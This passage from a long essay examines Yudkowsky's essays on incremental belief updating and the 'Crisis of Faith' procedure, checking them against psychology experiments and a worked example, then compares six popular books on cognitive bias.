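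Yudkowsky blames the resistance on debating, where opponents keep bringing up any point one concedes. He replies that reasoning is for choosing a side, which has to happen before the debate. He doesn't insist on exact figures, and says a "nonverbal weight of credence" will do as long as it moves in the right direction.

The next essay, *One Argument Against An Army*, describes how people avoid even this small step. In its example, Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of aiming meteors at its cities. The meteors fell near the border, there was unusual trading on the Sylvanian stock market beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". Somebody objects that Sylvania earns billions from trade with Freedonia. A believer recites the three suspicious facts, decides that they outweigh the one objection, and keeps her opinion. When somebody else objects that Sylvania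 has no space programme, she weighs the same three facts against that objection alone and keeps her opinion again. After a hundred such objections she feels surer than ever, although she has heard a hundred arguments against her opinion and nothing new in its favour.

Suppose she starts at even odds and gets one piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Three objections follow, each twice as likely if the claim is false. The correct odds at the end are

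1 × 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ½

or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33 per cent. If she instead sets the original evidence against each objection separately, she gets 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, every time, and stays at 67 per cent however many objections she hears. The believer in Yudkowsky's story does something worse, because she treats every win as a fresh reason for confidence and multiplies her existing odds by 2 to 1 again.

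| Probability of the claim | Counting everything once | Answering each objection separately | Adding each win to her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the supporting evidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After one objection | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| After two objections | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| After three objections | 33% | 67% | 97% |

A person who answers each objection separately reaches the correct figure after the first one. She goes wrong at the second, when she forgets that the first has already offset half of her supporting evidence. A reader could catch this mistake by asking how strongly she held the belief before the latest objection and whether she now holds it any less strongly.

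Yudkowsky offers no experiment on this habit, writing only that people appear to do it and that he has to watch himself. But psychologists have found something close to it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. They had people answer two-choice questions and then write down reasons for or against their answers. Writing a contradicting reason made people's confidence more accurate, but writing a supporting reason did not, presumably because they had already thought of it.

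One-sided evidence also misleads people who have no side to defend. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave some participants the arguments for one party in a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many "jurors" who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read. They were more confident than people who had read both sides, but generally less accurate. The believer in Sylvania's guilt gives herself the same kind of one-sided case each time she recites her three facts.

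### The job offers

These rules are no use to someone whose mind is already made up, and Yudkowsky thinks people make up their minds sooner than they notice. In *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* (3 October 2007), he quotes a finding by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. They discreetly asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average the colleagues gave their preferred job a probability of 66 per cent, but 23 of the 24 took it.

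Yudkowsky says that reading this in August 2003 changed the way he thought. He concluded that once he could guess what he would decide, he had probably already decided, and that people can usually guess within half a second of hearing a question. It follows that nobody should adopt a belief for bad reasons and trust themselves to drop it later if they can't justify it. He thinks people have very little time to think before an answer forms, and that they should use it.

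The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each colleague really had a 66 per cent chance of taking the preferred job, about 16 of them would have done so, and the chance of 23 or more is below one in a thousand. It is less clear what the gap means. In a draft of the paper included in *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky's 1990 report to the US Air Force, he and Griffin call the observation "suggestive but not conclusive". The colleagues may have enjoyed feeling free to choose, or may not have wanted to sound too sure of themselves, and in either case the 66 per cent was not quite what they believed.

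The draft's more interesting explanation is that the colleagues, asked how likely they were to choose a job, reported how strongly they preferred it. When the arguments favour job A by about 2 to 1, people tend to say that they have a two-thirds chance of choosing it. But a person whose slight preference for A lasts will take A nearly every time.

Tversky and Griffin then tested the idea on less important choices. They asked 60 Stanford students to predict which of two political or social statements they would pick in a poll, and gave them the poll a couple of months later. The students were 81 per cent confident on average and right 87 per cent of the time, a much smaller gap than with the job offers. In a game in which two players could cooperate or betray each other, people were 84 per cent confident about their own moves and right about 81 per cent of them, so confidence and accuracy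 nearly matched. The draft also mentions research in which people were overconfident about what they would do in unfamiliar situations. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, puts overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a series of experiments on people's predictions about themselves and others.

So the essay's title is true of some familiar choices and false of others. The study does not support the half second, since people weighing up job offers have usually thought about them for days. The study also concerns choices, and Yudkowsky extends it to questions of fact without further evidence. A person can make a large change in a belief, from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, and a study that records only which option she favours would miss it. A steady preference is also not necessarily a mistake, because the 23 colleagues may have been right about their jobs from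 the start. His advice is reasonable, but the experiments on motivated reasoning support it better than the job offers do.

### A story that does not fit

Someone who explains everything that happens never gets a signal to reconsider. Yudkowsky gives an example from his own life in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. A man in an internet chat room said a friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, and the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky found this odd, because he had read that ambulance crews take nearly everybody to hospital for fear of lawsuits. But doctors had often been calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and they had always been right, so he told the man the friend must be fine. The man later said his friend had made the whole thing up.

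Yudkowsky had felt that his explanation was "a little forced" but ignored the feeling. He writes that a rationalist's strength is to be "more confused by fiction than by reality", and wishes the feeling were an alarm siren instead of a quiet strain at the back of the mind. He mentions the same strain in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where a person feels it when arguing that a good life proves witchcraft.

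The advice makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose he had thought the odds were 9 to 1 that a medical story in the chat room was true. Paramedics might abandon a man with chest pains in one true story out of a hundred, but in one invented story out of five, because the inventor doesn't know how ambulances work. The detail is then 20 times as likely in an invented story, so the odds fall to 9 to 20, a 31 per cent chance that the story is true.

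The example is convenient because the story turned out to be false. Plenty of true stories also sound odd, so to know how far to trust the feeling, a reader would have to record how often odd-sounding stories prove true or false. Yudkowsky interprets the feeling carefully, as "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong", and takes it as a reason to look again without assuming which of the two is at fault.

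### Where the arithmetic misleads

All these calculations start from numbers that somebody has to supply. The woman who wondered about her colleague could have decided, after he took Friday off, that people who aren't looking for jobs do that 70 per cent of the time. Her confidence would then have risen only from 70 to 73 per cent. Readers can use the conservation rule to find contradictory numbers, but not consistent ones invented to suit a conclusion, because the rule holds for every pair of likelihoods. A witch-hunter who said that 90 per cent of witches and 10 per cent of innocent women show fear would obey the rule, provided he let the calm ones go, even though his numbers would be wrong.

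People usually guard against adjusting their probabilities afterwards by writing them down before looking at the evidence, as scientists do with their predictions, but this doesn't make the probabilities accurate. In a 2008 essay, *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky himself advises against making up figures from gut feeling and then calculating with them, because the brain often handles uncertainty better without numbers.

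Evidence can also be less than it seems. The correct answer of 33 per cent in the table assumes that the three objections are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, hearing one makes the others no more or less likely. If all three come from the same newspaper article, they may amount to a single objection. The correct odds are then 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, and the person who refused to go below 67 per cent was right. For two pieces of evidence the full rule is

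new odds = old odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

and the last term is hard to estimate. It also gives a stubborn person an excuse, because she can always say that her critics are copying each other. She should then ask whether the people who agree with her are copying each other too.

Another problem is that people compare only the explanations they have thought of. Suppose the Freedonians consider only two explanations for the suspicious facts, a Sylvanian attack and coincidence. They think these equally likely at first, and judge that the facts had a 10 per cent chance of turning up after an attack and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. They end up 91 per cent sure that Sylvania attacked. But perhaps Sylvanian astronomers saw the meteors coming, which would explain both the trading and the ambassador's remark. Suppose this third explanation starts at 10 per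 cent, the other two share the rest equally, and the facts had a 50 per cent chance of turning up if it were true. The probability of an attack then drops to 45 per cent.

The first calculation contained no mistakes. The only hint that something was missing was that the facts were unlikely on either explanation, with an overall chance of 5.5 per cent. Noticing confusion helps here, but unlikely things happen all the time, so a low figure doesn't prove that an explanation is missing. Yudkowsky's answer in principle is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry it out, so people still have to think of possibilities like the astronomers on their own.

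Finally, two people can both update correctly and still end up further apart. In the earlier example about gun bans, the two readers trusted different groups from the start, but this can happen even when people start with equal trust in a source. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a new website is equally likely to be honest, with reports that are right 90 per cent of the time, or dishonest, with reports that are right 20 per cent of the time. Ann is 80 per cent sure that a local bridge is unsafe, and Ben is 20 per cent sure. The website reports that the bridge is unsafe. Ann should now be 70 per cent confident that the site is honest, and Ben 28 per cent. Next it reports that the mayor took a bribe, which both of them had thought 50 per cent likely. Ann should now be 69 per cent confident that he did, and Ben 39 per cent.

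The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree, but this doesn't apply to Ann and Ben, who started from different ones. More evidence often leads such people to agree eventually. It won't change the mind of someone who starts at 0 or 100 per cent, because Bayes' rule never changes either figure.

### Whether probability is enough

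David Chapman, a former artificial intelligence researcher who writes about philosophy online, thinks these gaps make up most of the subject. In essays from 2013, he argued that probability theory helps people weigh hypotheses they already have, in terms they have already settled, and that finding the right terms is usually the hard part. A mechanic working on an engine that sometimes stalls has to decide what to measure, and whether Monday's and Thursday's stalls come from the same fault, before she can assign any probabilities.

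Chapman also objects on technical grounds to Jaynes's view, which Yudkowsky follows, that probability theory is an extension of logic. He argues that ordinary probability theory extends only the simple logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and not the richer logic mathematicians need for statements such as "every lock has some key that opens it". He also suspected that popular Bayesianism comes down to telling people not to be too sure and to pay attention to evidence, which is good advice but doesn't require a theorem.

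Scott Alexander replied the same year in *On First Looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, where he argued that the advice is much less obvious than Chapman supposes. Many people treat a claim as false if it hasn't been proved. Others notice that nothing is ever quite proved and decide that one opinion is as good as another. Alexander uses "Bayesianism" for the position between them, that people can be uncertain and still have better and worse guesses. He thinks it is useful to have a name for this even if people seldom do the calculations.

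This is a good defence of *Update Yourself Incrementally*, which is aimed at people who think one contrary fact must either destroy a theory or be explained away. It doesn't answer Chapman's main objection, because a person can hold every belief with suitable caution and still never think of the astronomers. Chapman seems right that the essays leave out much of good reasoning, though this counts more against the claim that Bayes' rule is the whole of rationality than against using the rule to catch particular mistakes.

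In a later essay, *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander himself gives intuition a large role. He suggests that people can refine their intuitions and learn to use the textbook techniques by working through many complicated cases and checking back once somebody has solved them. He describes his blog as a "dojo" where he and his readers do this a couple of times a week, and says their comments constantly change his mind. The practice depends on somebody eventually finding the answer, which he admits happens only sometimes.

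## Testing a belief one does not want to lose

People can know Bayes' rule and still avoid the evidence that would make them use it. Yudkowsky wrote a separate group of essays between October 2007 and October 2008 on testing beliefs that a person would hate to lose. Each offers an exercise or two, and the last combines them into a procedure that takes several hours. He cites no experiments that test the exercises. Most of his examples are religious, but he means the exercises for any belief that someone is attached to.

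Suppose Helen, a schoolteacher, has spent her evenings for six years writing a history of her town's railway. She has finished seven of its twelve chapters and wonders whether to give up the book. Her decision depends partly on a factual belief, which she writes at the top of a sheet of paper: "If I keep going, I will finish within two years." She writes her estimate of the probability, 70 per cent, next to it.

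### Doubting out of duty

In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, Yudkowsky borrows the novelist Roger Zelazny's distinction between wanting to be an author and wanting to write. People who criticise their beliefs because they think they ought to, he says, want to have investigated rather than to investigate. They answer a few objections, one at a time, until they feel they have done enough. They end up confident enough to keep their plans, but not so confident that other rationalists would question them.

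He thinks nothing can replace real curiosity, and admits that people can't summon it at will, any more than they can will a cold foot to feel warm. He does offer some aids. One is to ask whether an argument is new, and if it isn't, why one is thinking about it again. Another is to remember the conservation rule, so that someone at 70 per cent is as ready to drop to 69 as to rise to 71. (This is slightly loose, since the rule is only about the average.)

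The third aid is the Litany of Tarski, named after the logician Alfred Tarski. Someone wondering about a locked box says that if it contains a diamond, she wants to believe that it does, and if it doesn't, she wants to believe that it doesn't. She then thinks about how knowing the box was empty would help her.

*Get Curious*, a later LessWrong post, turns this into three steps. The reader should first feel that she doesn't know the answer, then want to know it, and only then ask which tests could settle it quickly. According to the post, most people who could manage the third step still go wrong because they can't reliably do the first two.

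If Helen doubted out of duty, she might ask whether anyone wants to read about a branch line. She already knows people do, because the hall was full when she spoke to the local history society, so the question would only reassure her. Instead, she writes down a question she can't answer, "How long did each finished chapter take me?", and below it her own litany: "If I will finish in two years, I want to believe that I will. If I won't, I want to believe that I won't."

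### Picturing life without the belief

Yudkowsky advises people to make an unwelcome possibility less frightening before they judge how likely it is. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* he describes meeting a woman who believed in souls and rejected cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, because she thought the soul would not stay with a frozen body. He suggested that she imagine what she would do in a world without souls, without arguing about whether that world was the real one. In the same way, someone who fears losing her job should work out how long her savings would last and look at what jobs are available before she estimates the risk.

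It is hard to imagine honestly how one would react to losing such a belief. Yudkowsky expects that believers who say morality would be impossible without God would behave much as atheists do if they lost their faith. He adds that people adapt better than they expect to. For example, people who become quadriplegic are less sad six months later than they thought they would be.

In *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a reality in which they are wrong. He wants to make being wrong less threatening, so that people can look at the evidence more calmly. When LessWrong users reposted the essay for discussion, one commenter didn't see how this was an argument, but the exercise isn't an argument, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as one. Kunda's caffeine study gives his approach some indirect support, because women who drank a lot of coffee resisted an article on caffeine only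 when it described the risks as serious.

A more serious problem is that picturing an outcome may make it seem more likely. Yudkowsky writes that visualising a world that isn't real "will do no harm", yet he had taught in *Burdensome Details* that detailed stories seem more probable than they are. Someone who imagines in detail how she would cope if her belief were false may begin to think that it is false. Picturing both outcomes in equal detail is a sensible precaution.

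Helen therefore writes two short lists of what follows if she won't finish the book and if she will. If she won't, she can turn three chapters into articles, give her notes and photographs to the county archive, and have her Thursdays back, but she will have to tell her sister, to whom she promised the dedication. If she will, she has two more years of Thursdays at her desk and then a book. Reading the first list, she finds that the part she dreads is the talk with her sister, which would last about ten minutes.

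### The part that hurts

The next step is to choose which doubts to consider. In *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, Yudkowsky says that the Orthodox Jewish tradition he was raised in encourages questions. A rabbi may raise the conflict between the seven days of creation and the age of the universe, because he has a clever answer ready. He is much less likely to dwell on God killing the firstborn children of Egypt, although the synagogue reads that story every year. Yudkowsky writes, "You're allowed to doubt. You're just not allowed to successfully doubt." He suspects that people avoid the painful point more from instinct than from training, as they avoid a hot stove.

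Yudkowsky tells readers to "deliberately think about whatever hurts the most", then to ask what intelligent opponents would say to their first reply and to their second. When they notice themselves flinching from an objection, he tells them to bring it back to mind and consider it.

Pain doesn't reliably show where a belief is weak, though. One reader of the rerun of *Crisis of Faith* flinched from certain thoughts only because he already accepted that they were true and didn't like dwelling on them. Sometimes the best objection doesn't hurt. A commenter on the rerun of *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points* pointed out that the strongest case against a view in political economy may be technical, and that someone who doesn't know the vocabulary won't feel its force. Another thought that talking to clever people who disagree would be more productive than searching for painful thoughts,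 and Mercier and Sperber would probably agree.

To make the pain bearable, Yudkowsky recommends repeating a passage that his readers call the Litany of Gendlin, after its author, the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. Gendlin says that what is true is already so, and that owning up to it doesn't make it worse: "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it."

This is true of Helen's missing chapters, which are missing whether she admits it or not. It is less obviously true when the admission itself does harm. One commenter who had begun to doubt the Christianity she grew up with wrote that her family's social life and business depended on it. Others thought some people are better off deluded, and mentioned the placebo effect and the widowed person who believes a late spouse was faithful. Yudkowsky declined to qualify his rule that people are better off rejecting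 a false belief, and replied that anybody still qualifying it was not the intended audience. The objectors seem right that some truths only hurt, but their point is hard to use as advice, since a person has to learn such a truth to know she should have avoided it.

Helen's painful thoughts are that she hasn't written a page since March, and that she may enjoy being someone who is writing a book more than she enjoys writing it. She answers the first by saying that school has been busy. She then asks herself what a blunt colleague would say to that, and writes, "It was just as busy the year I wrote two chapters."

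### The full procedure

Yudkowsky put the exercises together in October 2008 in *Crisis of Faith*. His example is Robert Aumann, who proved the theorem about ideal reasoners and is an Orthodox Jew. Yudkowsky assumes that Aumann must have questioned his faith at some point, and concludes that brilliance and knowledge of Bayesian mathematics are not enough to reject a belief whose flaws a ten-year-old could see. Readers who don't share his certainty about religion can still accept the general point. People need a method that works while they are still unsure, because by the time they know a belief is false, they have already rejected it.

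He suggests considering a crisis of faith when a belief

- has been in one's mind for a long time,
- has a cloud of familiar arguments and refutations around it,
- has cost time, money or public declarations,
- has emotional consequences, or
- has become mixed up with one's personality.

These signs show that ordinary doubt probably won't be enough to test a belief, and that someone who can't doubt it effectively would hold it whether it was true or not. They don't show that the belief is false. Yudkowsky says they apply to the biologist Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution as well as to the Pope's Catholicism.

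Yudkowsky advises readers to prepare by resting the day before, setting aside uninterrupted hours, finding a quiet place and clearing their minds of the standard arguments. He holds fellow atheists to this last requirement too. In his view, an atheist who tells believers to use Occam's razor (the rule of preferring simpler explanations) is reciting what his friends approve of, much like a believer who says that God's ways are mysterious. In a real crisis of faith, the atheist would also have to ask whether he understands Occam's razor and whether it supports his conclusion.

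The components include the weak points, curiosity and the two litanies, under which Yudkowsky puts the effort to picture a world without the belief. He also tells readers to

- look at the subject afresh, before stock phrases fill in the answer,
- want to become stronger,
- be suspicious if they got many ideas from a source they no longer trust and every one still seems right,
- admit a large mistake all at once,
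- catch the thoughts they flinch away from,
- resist crediting a good thing with every other virtue, and
- put off proposing an answer until they have discussed the problem thoroughly, and try for five minutes before giving up.

The remaining items are his earlier warnings about rationalisation, stopping an inquiry when it is convenient, and burdensome details, and warnings about answers that only end the questioning and phrases that only win applause.

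All five signs apply to Helen's book, so she keeps a Saturday free and goes to the library. She checks the dates on her files to answer the question she left open. She has written seven chapters in six years, a little over ten months each, so at that pace the other five will take more than four years. To finish in two, she would have to write about twice as fast. Most of the research is done, so this is possible, but she lowers her estimate from 70 per cent to 40.

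Then she looks for a test. Rereading the first chapter to see whether it is any good would not be one. She would probably like it 95 per cent of the time if she were going to finish and 90 per cent of the time if she weren't, so liking it would move her only from 40 to 41 per cent. Five chapters in two years means half a chapter every ten weeks, so she decides to try to write half of chapter eight in the next ten weeks of term. She thinks she would manage this 80 per cent of the time if she were on course to finish, and 30 per cent of the time if not. Success would raise her confidence to

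0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64

and failure would lower it to 16 per cent. She writes both figures down before she begins, with the date on which she will check, and notes that she will go on at 64 and stop at 16. This is a real test because she could fail it, and because she has said in advance what failing would mean.

Yudkowsky opens the essay by saying that it isn't a true crisis of faith unless things could just as easily go either way. A commenter objected that aiming for even odds is a very bad idea, since a baseless belief would then survive half the time. Another thought he meant only that people should reset their starting point, but even that would be a mistake for a well-supported belief, because it throws away the evidence. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky gives a better standard: a doubt that would destroy a false belief "and only a false" one. The exercise should be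 judged by how much more often it removes false beliefs than true ones.

### What readers reported

In April 2009, LessWrong users were arguing about whether advanced rationality was useful in daily life. Yudkowsky replied with *That Crisis thing seems pretty useful*, in which he called the procedure his strongest example of a real-world use for his essays. He thought people might use the full version only once or twice every year or two, but could practise its parts daily.

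Scott Alexander, who then posted as Yvain, was sceptical of the technique. He wrote that most intelligent people already stop and think when the evidence turns against them, and that many have stayed up all night deciding whether to end a relationship. The technique would be useful only if it made people do this more often or more accurately, and if they then acted on the result. He thought the first unlikely and the second fairly likely, but compared the technique to a drug that should cure liver disease, based on what doctors know about the liver, and then does nothing in a trial. He asked everyone who had used the formal technique how often they had used it, on what questions, and whether they had changed their minds.

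The discussion produced very few reports of results. One commenter had met somebody who used the full technique after reading the essay and changed his mind about something important, with practical results. The same commenter had tried it in a coffee shop, picked the most emotionally difficult topic from a list, then "changed my mind about whether I wanted to think that one through". The commenter got further with a second topic, which brought "some but not huge change". Another user had applied several of the component techniques with good success. Under the original essay, one reader had reported finishing a crisis, which was really difficult and ended in "continue, for now". Others who used the technique may not have replied, but this is thin evidence for what Yudkowsky regarded as his strongest example. It is also awkward that the coffee shop attempt broke down at the most painful topic,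 where he says the effort should go.

The commenter's written steps are more practical than the essay. They include finding a reason to care about the accurate answer, listing reasons one might cling to the belief even if it is false, and asking what each person one respects would balk at.

Alexander also worried that the exercise might push people to reject a correct belief in order to look rational. Suppose people stage a hundred crises, and thirty of the beliefs are false. If the procedure removes 80 per cent of the false beliefs and 10 per cent of the true ones, they lose 24 false beliefs and 7 true ones, which is a net gain. If the wish to look rational raises the second figure to 40 per cent, they lose 28 true beliefs and are worse off than if they had done nothing. Nobody knows the real figures. The reader who decided to continue shows that people can keep a belief, but the essay's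 main example of success is a believer who leaves a religion, so readers may well learn to be proud of giving up a belief rather than keeping it.

*Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, another LessWrong post, offers a partial remedy. It advises people to beware of rapid changes of belief and to build safeguards and alternatives into their plans, because theories people are almost certain of turn out wrong fairly often. Helen can follow this advice by keeping her notes in a box for a year before giving them to the archive.

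Some readers doubted that anyone should do this in a few hours. One said a proper crisis takes months, since a person who has been badly wrong about something for years ought to rethink it slowly. Another had made an extraordinary effort to stay a Christian for about sixteen years, and gave up only when he was worn out. He warned that people who try hard are more likely to find ways of keeping a belief, and advised holding beliefs loosely from the start. A third agreed and said that changing her mind had always felt like quitting.

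The exercise on weak points has had stronger effects on individuals. In the discussion when the essay was rerun, one reader called it "absolutely essential" to leaving Christianity because it led them to finish thoughts that had come and gone for years. Another reader's willpower ran out after a few seconds, and they then spent a long time "sulking over how worthless I am for not being a proper ..." One account can't show how common that reaction is, but Yudkowsky tells readers, figuratively, to stick a knife in their heart and wiggle it, and he doesn't tell them when to stop.

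### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a much shorter instruction. They suggested that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, the death penalty study that Kunda cites and a study of how people test an impression of someone's personality. In some conditions they told people to consider the opposite, and in others they used materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods worked better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as they could.

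This supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of dutiful doubt. People who simply try to be fair don't know what to do differently, whereas a specific question gives them something to do. Helen could ask herself whether she would have objected that the early chapters were unusual if the dates on her files had shown five months a chapter.

The instruction has also reduced anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had car experts estimate the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. The price influenced the experts less if they first listed arguments against it. Koriat and colleagues' earlier experiment on contradicting reasons is consistent with this result.

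But listing more reasons why a belief might be wrong does not always reduce bias more. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have predicted it. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 48 per cent chance of winning, on average. Others learned who had won and then said what chance they would have given the winner beforehand, which averaged 58 per cent. Those who also had to list ten ways the loser could have won gave 68 per cent, so the exercise made the bias worse. Those who listed two ways gave 54 per cent, which was not reliably different from either 48 or 58.

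The students found it hard to think of ten ways the war could have gone differently, and seem to have concluded that there weren't many. The groups had only about twenty students each, and none of the students had a stake in the war. But *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire in two more experiments, including one in which people contracted their brow muscles while thinking, as if the task were difficult. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, listing twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 presidential election might have gone differently also backfired, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

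Someone who follows *Crisis of Faith* and spends hours hunting for objections may take the difficulty of finding an eighth as a sign that the belief is sound. Helen should probably write down her two or three strongest objections and ask her colleague for more. If she can't think of any others, she may just not have shown the book to enough people.

The support for the essays' steps therefore varies a good deal. Asking how the same evidence would look if it pointed the other way has the best support, followed by writing down a few contrary reasons. Buehler's experiment supports Helen's use of her own past record, which she took from *Planning Fallacy*. The line of retreat has only indirect support. The litanies, the use of pain as a guide and the long day of effort rest on Yudkowsky's introspection and a few readers' accounts.

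Even the better-supported steps come from experiments in which people judged research summaries, car prices and quiz answers, not beliefs they had built their lives around. None of these experiments tested whether the full procedure gives better answers than simply sitting down and thinking, a question Alexander raised in 2009.

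## How popular books on bias compare

Far more people have learned about bias from bestsellers than from the Sequences. Six of those books cover much of the same material, sometimes with the same experiments, but their writers give readers very different advice about what to do about bias.

### Six books

Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), describes the mind as two characters. System 1 is quick and effortless, and sees at a glance that the woman in a photograph is angry. System 2 is slow and has to concentrate, for instance to multiply 17 by 24. System 1 keeps suggesting impressions, System 2 usually accepts them without much checking, and some of them are wrong. (Kahneman stresses that the systems are useful fictions, and that no part of the brain corresponds to either.)

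Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, wrote *Predictably Irrational* (2008) mainly about what people buy and what they will pay. In one experiment he offered 100 business students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: the website for $59, the printed magazine for $125, or both for $125. Eighty-four chose both, and nobody chose print alone. When he removed the print-only option, only 32 chose both, because the combined subscription now looked less like a bargain.

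The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli covers 99 errors in *The Art of Thinking Clearly* (2013), giving each about three pages. He wrote the chapters as newspaper columns, and the book has sold more than three million copies.

Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson, both social psychologists, wrote *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)* (2007) about self-justification. They explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas, such as "I am a decent person" and "I have just done something cruel". They imagine two students with much the same mild opinion about cheating. In a hard exam, one cheats and the other resists. Each then finds reasons for the choice, and before long the cheater thinks cheating is trivial and the other student thinks it is disgraceful.

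Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is also about motivated reasoning. She compares it to a soldier defending a position, and contrasts it with the outlook of a scout, who may hope the enemy is weak but has to report what is there. In *Rationality*, published the same year, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the view that the human brain is a "basket of delusions". He spends most of the book teaching tools of good reasoning such as logic, probability and game theory, with a chapter on each.

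| Work | Standard of correct thinking | Room for motivated reasoning | Whose errors | Main advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | Probability theory and decision theory | One of six books, and essays elsewhere | The reader's own | Update in small steps and test cherished beliefs | Experiments, thought experiments, personal anecdotes |
| Kahneman | Statistics and consistent choice | Little | Other people's first, then one's own | Learn the names of errors, slow down when much is at stake, use procedures | Mostly journal research, much of it his own |
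| Ariely | The rational buyer of economics textbooks | Some, chiefly on ownership and cheating | Everybody's, especially as shoppers | Notice the situations that mislead people and change them | Mostly his own experiments |
| Dobelli | Logic and sensible decisions, loosely defined | A few of 99 chapters | The reader's own | Go through a list of errors before a big decision | Short summaries of other people's research |
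| Tavris and Aronson | The facts of each case, with no formal theory | Nearly the whole book | Mostly other people's, as a lesson | Admit mistakes early | Experiments, court cases, history |
| Galef | Beliefs that match the world, held with the right confidence | Nearly the whole book | The reader's own | Imagine the case reversed and take pride in changing one's mind | Case histories, some research |
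| Pinker | Logic, probability, decision theory and game theory | Part of one chapter | Mostly the public's | Learn the tools and support institutions that use them | Established mathematics and journal research |

The most important difference between the writers is how much they say about the effect of wishes on reasoning. Kahneman says little about it because of his research with Tversky. In the 1970s most social scientists assumed that people were generally rational, and blamed emotions such as fear and hatred for most of the exceptions. Kahneman and Tversky found systematic errors in people who had nothing at stake, and traced them to "the design of the machinery of cognition". None of the 38 chapter titles in Kahneman's book mentions motivated reasoning, though he says that emotion has become much more important in the study of intuition.

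Kahneman tells a story about the chief investment officer of a large firm who put tens of millions of dollars into Ford shares because a car show had impressed him. Kahneman's explanation is that the man replaced a hard question, whether the shares were cheap, with an easy one, whether he liked the cars. That accounts well for the purchase. Tavris and Aronson would be more interested in what the man would say a year later if the shares had halved in value. By then he would have a reputation to protect, so reminding him of the right question might do little good.

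The books also differ in what they count as an error. Kahneman often tests people for consistency, for example by showing that they prefer one gamble when he describes it in terms of gains and another when he describes it in terms of losses. He hesitates to call people irrational for failing such tests, because he thinks no finite mind could meet the economists' standard of perfect consistency. Yudkowsky and Galef care more about accuracy. A test of consistency can't detect opinions that agree with one another but are wrong about the world.

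### Kahneman's doubts about self-correction

Kahneman did not think his research had made him a better thinker. *Why Smart People Are Stupid* (2012) quotes his remark that his intuition is "just as prone to overconfidence, extreme predictions, and the planning fallacy" as it was before he studied them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he adds that he has improved only at recognising situations in which errors are likely, and that he has become much better at recognising other people's errors than his own. The finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense reproduces a later exchange in which he told the writer Sam Harris that he was still very overconfident after fifty years.

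Kahneman's best example comes from the 1970s, when he led a team writing a textbook on judgment for Israeli schools. He asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and the guesses centred on two years. Then he asked a colleague who knew about such projects how long comparable teams had needed. The colleague, whose own guess had been like everyone else's, said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

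These experts on exactly this kind of mistake correctly did what *Planning Fallacy* advises, then ignored the result. The colleague remembered the figures but had not used them until Kahneman asked.

Kahneman explains his pessimism with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. She can only learn to recognise the pattern and distrust what she sees. One of his teachers gave similar advice to trainee psychotherapists. Some patients describe a string of therapists who failed them and quickly make the new one feel uniquely able to help. The teacher told the students that such a patient was probably a psychopath. He didn't expect them to stop feeling sympathy, but wanted them to treat a strong attraction to a patient with that history as a danger sign.

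Kahneman argues that most errors come without a visible warning sign, so System 2 may not detect them. Questioning every impression would be "impossibly tedious", so he recommends learning which situations tend to produce mistakes and trying harder when a lot depends on the answer. He admits that people are least likely to follow this advice when they most need it.

### Other people's errors, and procedures

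He therefore wrote his book to give people better words for conversations at the office water cooler, where they might discuss a colleague's investments or the company's new policy. He chose this setting because other people's mistakes are easier to see than one's own and more fun to talk about. He compares this to medicine, where a doctor needs the names of diseases to recognise them. He ends the first chapter with three sentences for readers to try out, all about somebody other than the speaker. He expects the speaker to benefit somewhat too, because people who anticipate intelligent gossip about their choices have a strong reason to examine those choices.

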